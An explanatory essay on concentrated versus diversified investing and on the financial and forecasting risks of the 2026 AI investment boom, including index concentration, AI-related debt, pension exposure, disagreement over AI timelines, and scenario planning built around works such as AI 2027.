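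Supporters of concentration also point to famous investors, but people remember the ones who succeeded. In *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, Ziemba and MacLean note that George Soros's fund had more than half of its listed shares in one oil company in September 2008, and that Warren Buffett also held few positions. They also mention Victor Niederhoffer, a trader who seemed to alternate between very high returns and collapse. Mohnish Pabrai, another of their examples, staked 10% of his wealth on an investment with an 80% chance of at least doubling within two years and a 1% chance of losing everything, where the Kelly criterion recommended 97.5%.

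### A few winners and many losers

Both sides of the argument use the same evidence about the stock market. In *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, Bessembinder (2018) calculated how much more every listed American company had earned for its shareholders since 1926 than short-term government debt would have. The best 4% of companies accounted for the entire net gain. *Wealth Creation in the U.S. Public Stock Markets 1926 to 2019* (Bessembinder, 2020) extended the count to 26,168 companies and found that 57.8% of stocks had reduced their shareholders' wealth.

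Supporters of concentration can argue that an investor should find the 4% and ignore the rest, but supporters of diversification can reply that an investor who owns few companies will probably miss them. Which is right depends on how well the investor can choose. The table shows the chance of owning at least one of the best 4% for an investor who chooses at random and for one whose every pick is three times as likely to be a winner.

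| Companies owned | Random choice | Three times better than random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 12% |
| 4 | 15% | 40% |
| 20 | 56% | 92% |
| 100 | 98% | Almost 100% |

The average investor in Goetzmann and Kumar's study owned four companies. Even a remarkably skilled investor with so few would probably own none of the big winners. The figures are only a rough guide, because Bessembinder measured gains in dollars, which favours companies that were already large. The W. P. Carey School of Business (2018), where Bessembinder teaches, quotes his view that the results help explain why poorly diversified funds usually underperform. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* adds that when many people hold only a few shares, great wealth is weak evidence of skill, since some of them were bound to own Apple early.

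Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, depend even more on rare successes. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of returning 200 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. The money doubles on average, but a fund with five such companies has a 95% chance of losing everything. That chance falls to 37% with 100 independent companies and to 5% with 300. An investor following the Kelly criterion would put only about 0.5% of their wealth into each. Skewed returns are a reason to accept many failures. They justify investing in just a few companies only if the fund can pick winners or help its companies succeed. It may not have time to do that for 300 companies.

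Concentration is also reasonable when a loss cannot reduce the money someone will have available to invest later. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return, because a loss this week does not affect next week's dollar. A company with a fixed yearly budget for experiments is in a similar position if it can afford to lose the whole budget, and so is a saver who puts 2% of her money into one promising firm. This reasoning does not apply to a company that borrows to build a single huge factory, because a failure may leave it with nothing to invest the following year.

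## Investment and forecasts about artificial intelligence in 2026

In late 2026, a great deal of money depends on the forecast that artificial intelligence will keep improving quickly and that the companies building it will earn very large profits. The savings of people who own a broad index fund depend heavily on this forecast, often without their having chosen it.

### How much money depends on AI

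The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up 37.3% of its value in 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices. At the height of the dot-com boom the top ten made up 27%, according to the investment firm Real Investment Advice. *The illusion of diversification in an AI-obsessed market* (Atefi, 2026) quotes the 2025 figure and a 2026 estimate from J.P. Morgan Asset Management that ten technology companies with a big stake in the data-centre boom make up about 40% of the index. If those ten companies lost half their value and nothing else moved, the index would fall by about 20%.

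Spending by the largest cloud-computing companies has exceeded estimates. In February, Axios' *AI concentration is everywhere* (2026) cited a forecast by the bank UBS of up to $700 billion for the year. By September, the University of Chicago's Clark Center, in *AI Risks* (2026), put the figure at about $800 billion. It also quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. Investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP, so the 2028 forecast is within the historical range. This is only mildly reassuring, because a boom of normal size for a new technology can still end in a crash.

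More of the money invested in AI is now borrowed. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the US Federal Reserve's November stability report, puts AI-related debt issued by October 2026 at more than $680 billion, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of the bonds issued by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6% in 2023. In July, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, put the share at nearly half of all investment-grade bonds, probably because he counted more borrowers as AI-related.

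Much of the risk of investing in AI does not appear on balance sheets. The Fed estimated that future leases and guarantees for data centres come to about $3 trillion, as the Chinese news agency 财联社 reports in *美联储重磅报告* (2026). Chicago Booth Review's *Money turning into pixels* describes one such guarantee, a $6.3 billion deal from September 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy, until early 2032, any data-centre capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave could not sell. If demand for AI falls, Nvidia will have to pay for CoreWeave's unsold capacity just as its own chip sales fall.

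### What central banks and economists make of it

Several official bodies have warned about the risks of AI investment. The European Central Bank (ECB) judged in its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". It added that real demand is hard to gauge because AI companies finance one another. At an ECB forum described in 财联社's *AI究竟是福是祸？* (2026), the IMF's Tobias Adrian, one of the economists behind the scenario weights that the Bank of England used, worried most that technology companies and the investors who buy their shares are both borrowing. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that a reversal in AI spending could push some economies into recession. The ECB thought banks had little direct exposure but could lose money through their links with funds that have more.

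*Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk in November Survey* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 34% of fund managers in Bank of America's November poll named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk. This awareness distinguishes the case from the models in which everyone forgets about a recession. But the partners of Long-Term Capital Management also named the event that later ruined them, and they still borrowed too much.

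The Clark Center regularly polls more than 40 finance professors for its *Finance Panel*. In autumn 2026 it asked them whether the AI boom had made the economy and share prices much more vulnerable to "a single concentrated source of tail risk". Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* includes three of the replies. Loretta Mester agreed, pointing to the hyperscalers' weight in the indices and their rising debt. Steve Kaplan agreed too, but thought the expected benefits were high enough to make the risk well worth taking. John Cochrane disagreed because he considers wars and financial crises, which hit many industries at once, bigger dangers.

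Kaplan's point is good but incomplete. High expected benefits justify owning AI shares, but they don't determine how many to own. Under the Kelly criterion, even a favourable bet can ruin someone who stakes too much on it.

The second question was whether financing from suppliers such as Nvidia adds substantially to the risk. Darrell Duffie thought it makes the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker thought it makes the system less fragile, because chipmakers that lend to their customers keep the losses away from banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey, who helped run the Duke survey of finance chiefs, was uncertain. He compared Nvidia to the telecoms suppliers Lucent and Nortel, which lent to their customers in 1999, but noted that Nvidia's loans are small relative to its cash flow. Parker's argument is weaker for pension funds than for banks, because pension funds own so much of Nvidia.

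### Looking through a pension fund

In October 2026 the UK's Pensions Regulator published guidance for trustees on AI risks that a diversified portfolio can hide. According to Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios*, the regulator expects trustees to add up their direct and indirect exposure to AI across all asset types, test the portfolio against severe but plausible scenarios, and check whether diversification would still work if correlations changed in a downturn. It also expects them to challenge their advisers and act in proportion to their scheme's circumstances.

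Take an invented pension fund that owns no technology fund at all. Only the 40% in the first row is a real estimate.

| Holding | Share of portfolio | Part that depends on AI | AI exposure, share of portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| "Value" share fund | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Corporate bonds | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Power companies | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Cash | 5% | 0% | 0% |
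| Total | 100% | | 31% |

The power companies are included because, according to Atefi, an energy firm that grows by supplying data centres belongs to the same investment cycle. If AI-dependent shares fall by 60% and AI-dependent bonds by 20%, the fund loses 18%. If the crash also causes its other shares to fall by 20%, it loses 28%. The trustees can reduce that loss by moving money into assets with other sources of income. Atefi suggests property, bonds, cash, precious metals and profitable companies that investors have not bid up in the excitement over AI. The trustees would need to check what each investment contains, since bonds can also depend on AI, as some do in this example.

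### Three claims in one story

The case for AI shares usually combines three claims: AI will advance quickly, the companies building it will make large profits, and today's share prices are low enough to leave investors a good return. Someone might give the first claim a 90% chance of being true, the second a 60% chance if the first is true, and the third a 50% chance if the first two are true. The chance that all three are true is then 27%, so a person can be confident about the technology and still have good reason to doubt the investment.

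Britain's railway boom of the 1840s shows that a technology can reshape an economy even if its share prices crash. Investment reached about 7% of GDP, and investors were broadly right that railways would reshape the economy, but share prices fell by two thirds, according to Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy*. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said at the ECB forum that the internet outgrew everyone's expectations, but there was still a dot-com crash. Profits often go to companies that arrive later. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), the history of cars and broadband strongly suggests that most of today's big AI companies won't make the gains they hope for.

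According to Atefi, the consultancy Gartner calculated that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in total AI revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and financing and earn a 12% return. Gartner forecasts no more than $3.6 trillion from companies and consumers, so actual revenue would have to be at least 2.4 times the forecast. But that forecast is a single figure for a market that barely existed five years ago, and it should be given as a wide range. Owners could also earn less than 12% without losing the money they invested.

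The third claim depends on the share price. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and its shares are worth $400 billion, or 40 times its earnings. Its profits double in five years, but investors by then expect less of it and pay only 20 times earnings. The shares are still worth $400 billion, so their owners have gained nothing apart from dividends. For them to earn 10% a year at that lower multiple, profits would have had to more than triple. In February 2026, Advisor Perspectives estimated that Nvidia's value would fall by about $1.5 trillion if its price dropped to the average multiple of earnings for the S&P 500.

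Share prices can also fall because the technology succeeds. Wealth Professional's *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* summarises a model of this described by ECB researchers. While only a few firms use a new technology, its failure would hurt only those firms, and investors can diversify that risk away. Once the whole economy relies on it, they can't, so they demand a higher return for holding any shares, and prices drop. In the researchers' other model, overconfident investors bid prices up beyond what the technology could justify, and the later fall is sharper.

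Slok set out two scenarios at the ECB forum, both bad for many investors. In one, AI disappoints and the money spent on it earns too little. In the other, AI succeeds so well that it replaces workers, who then spend less, causing a recession. Investors felt some of the second fear in early 2026, when shares in software firms plummeted because AI seemed likely to take over their business.

Even when experts assume that AI will succeed, they find it hard to say who would gain. In an earlier poll, the Clark Center asked its finance panel to assume a productivity boom and say whether it would reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar staff. With responses weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed, 21% disagreed and 8% strongly disagreed, according to the Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. The economist Anil Kashyap said there were "just too many scenarios to quantify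 this".

### How far apart the forecasts are

Well-informed people disagree by decades even about the first claim, on the pace of progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

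In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Later that month, in a debate that Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development and surpass every human expert before 2029.

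These dates are for different achievements, which explains part of the gap between them. AI could match the best researchers years before it can do every office job well, and full automation would take longer still. Erdil's forecast is the most useful of the three for a planner because it includes both a median and the chance of an early upheaval. A company that heard only "2040" would prepare for slow change, although Erdil gives a one-in-five chance of upheaval within little more than two years.

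Patel's change of mind could be a sensible response to strong evidence or an overreaction like those professional economists make in their inflation forecasts. One way to judge is to ask how much more likely the advances in mathematics were if expert-level AI was close than if it was far off. Computers can check mathematical answers, which makes it easier to train AI on mathematics than on most jobs. The advances are therefore some evidence that expert-level AI is close, but weaker evidence than equally fast progress in management or law would be.

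### Confidence in slow progress has failed too

Forecasters can be too certain of slow progress as well as of fast progress, though sceptics sometimes treat a late date as the cautious choice. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by the end of 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% on average, and experts in the field put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025.

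One miss is weak evidence, but the institute also checked three other AI benchmarks from the same tournament. Across all four, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress. All four results reflect the same general advance in language models, so they are rather weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

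Two well-known writers on AI risk had also made public predictions about the olympiad. Paul Christiano, who expected fairly gradual progress, put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8% or less, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps, put it above 16%. If those numbers fairly represent the two views, then by Bayes' rule the result should at least double the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Someone who had thought Christiano's view four times as likely should now consider it at most twice as likely.

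This evidence means that a forecaster who expects expert-level AI in 2050 should still assign substantial probability to its arriving in the next few years. It doesn't show that the earliest dates are right. Solving olympiad problems is a long way from doing every office job, and forecasters who underestimated progress on olympiad problems may still overestimate how soon AI will do all office work.

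### "AI 2027" as a test of scenario writing

*AI 2027*, the most widely read scenario about AI, appeared in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI learns to do its programmers' work in early 2027, then takes over the company's research and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of that year. In one ending, the United States and China race ahead and the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

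AI 2027 does much of what Pierre Wack asked of scenarios at Shell. It explains what causes what, has a memorable name, and is specific enough for readers to compare with events. The AI Futures Project, which published it, made that comparison in early 2026 and found that, on quantitative measures, progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

AI 2027 is much less useful for testing a plan. Its two endings split only in late 2027, after the same very rapid progress, so a government that prepared for both would still have no plan for a future in which that progress takes until 2045. By contrast, half of the scenarios that Wack's team at Shell wrote in 1972 had no oil shortage.

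The title of AI 2027 led many people to think it was predicting 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's own median when the scenario came out was 2028. To see how the two measures can differ, suppose someone thinks the chance that the AI it describes arrives is 8% in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 11% in 2029, and 48% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is an 82% chance that 2027 is wrong. The chance that every event in a month-by-month story comes true is far smaller, though the detail makes the story more persuasive.

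By late 2025 Kokotajlo was giving a date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Some critics took this as an admission that the forecast had failed. A move of about two years is a modest revision for someone whose range already covered decades, but it looks like a retreat to a reader who remembers only the title. AI 2027 had also reached people with the power to act on it, including the American vice-president, JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it. It could easily have shown the probability distribution on the first page, next to the story.

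### Official scenarios

Official bodies have mostly outlined several possible futures instead of forecasting one in detail. In a 2025 article on AI and living standards, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas charted paths for income per person ranging from slightly faster growth to an explosion in wealth or human extinction. They saw little evidence for giving much weight to either extreme. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*, published in 2026, describes four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The IMF's January 2026 forecast kept a central projection and added two alternatives for that year. A moderate fall in AI share prices would lower world growth by about 0.4 percentage points, and faster gains from AI would raise it by up to 0.3.

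| Exercise | Range of progress it covers | What a planner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Very fast, with two endings | Trace causes and look for early signs |
| Dallas Fed | Small gains to upheaval | See how wide the possibilities are |
| OECD | Stalled to accelerating | Test a policy against slow and fast progress |
| IMF | A fall in share prices, or faster gains | Estimate the effect on growth |

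The OECD's four scenarios suit a government deciding what to spend on retraining workers, because a programme can do well if progress continues but prove useless if it accelerates. However, the list does not indicate how likely each scenario is, so officials may choose "continues" as the safe middle. The IMF's exercise is the most practical for a finance ministry, but also the narrowest. Its alternatives cover one year and moderate changes, so they exclude both a collapse like that of 2008 and anything like *AI 2027*.

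A planner could combine the two approaches by writing a causal account of each of the OECD's four futures, as detailed as *AI 2027*. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) describes a survey in which experts largely agreed that AI would reshape the economy but disagreed sharply about how much. The planner could use a survey like that to weight the four futures, after checking how accurate the experts' earlier ranges were.

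### Hedging between early and late arrival

People who can't tell whether powerful AI is three years away or thirty can prepare for both. Investors can hedge by owning assets whose value doesn't depend on AI succeeding. An office worker whose job AI might take could instead buy some AI shares, because they may rise if AI lowers her wages. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), by the economist Brigitte Roth Tran, makes a similar argument for charities. They may do well to invest in companies whose success worsens the problem they work on, since they will then have more money when they most need it. The worker's hedge is imperfect, because in Slok's successful scenario she could lose her job in a recession that also brings down her shares.

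Research groups can divide their staff. Suppose a group of ten works on making AI safe, and can put people on quick fixes, which help only if powerful AI comes soon, or on deeper research, which helps only if it comes late. If the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people on it, the tenth person adds much less than the first, and the best split is:

*staff on quick fixes ÷ staff on deep research = (chance of early arrival ÷ chance of late arrival)²*

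With a 40% chance of early arrival, a group of ten should have about three people work on quick fixes and seven on deep research. With a 50% chance, the group should split evenly. A group certain of either date would put all ten people on one side and have no useful work if it was wrong.

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed that companies and governments tie their actions to events instead of dates. They promise that if an AI system gains a certain dangerous ability, such as helping novices to make a biological weapon, specific protections must be in place. People who expect that ability in 2027 can agree on the same promise as people who expect it in 2040. The promise imposes little burden if the ability never appears.

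A promise to add protections once a warning sign appears works only if they can be ready in time. If a government needs three years to build secure facilities and train inspectors, but the AI ability arrives six months after the first warning sign, a government that waits for the sign will be two and a half years late. The slow work therefore has to start before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. A government that expects AI to arrive late will resent paying for this work, even though it provides the option to act quickly.

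### Bets that pay only if made fully and early

The best objection to hedging is that some projects are worthless when half done. In the research example, if neither kind of work produced anything with fewer than eight people, the three-and-seven split would fail in both futures, and so would a five-and-five split. With a 40% chance of early arrival, the group should then put everyone on deep research and accept a 40% chance that their work will come too late. Hyperscalers can make a similar case. A company that builds half a data centre has nothing to rent out, and one that waits two years to see how demand develops may lose customers, chips and power connections to its rivals.

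The argument is strongest when the minimum size is real and early movers keep their lead. Neither condition is certain for data centres, because companies can build them one at a time and the chips inside may lose much of their value within a few years as better ones come out. A latecomer could then buy more computing power for the same money. A hyperscaler that pays from its own profits can survive a mistake that would bankrupt one that borrowed. The Fed noted that strong cash flow had limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until 2026.

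Even when each project must commit fully to one forecast, a funder of several projects can diversify. A foundation that funds two research groups can ask one to prepare for advanced AI arriving early and the other for it arriving late. Shareholders normally get the same protection by owning many companies that each make a different bold bet. The S&P 500 offers much less of this protection in 2026, because its largest companies are building for the same future and some are guaranteeing one another's debts.
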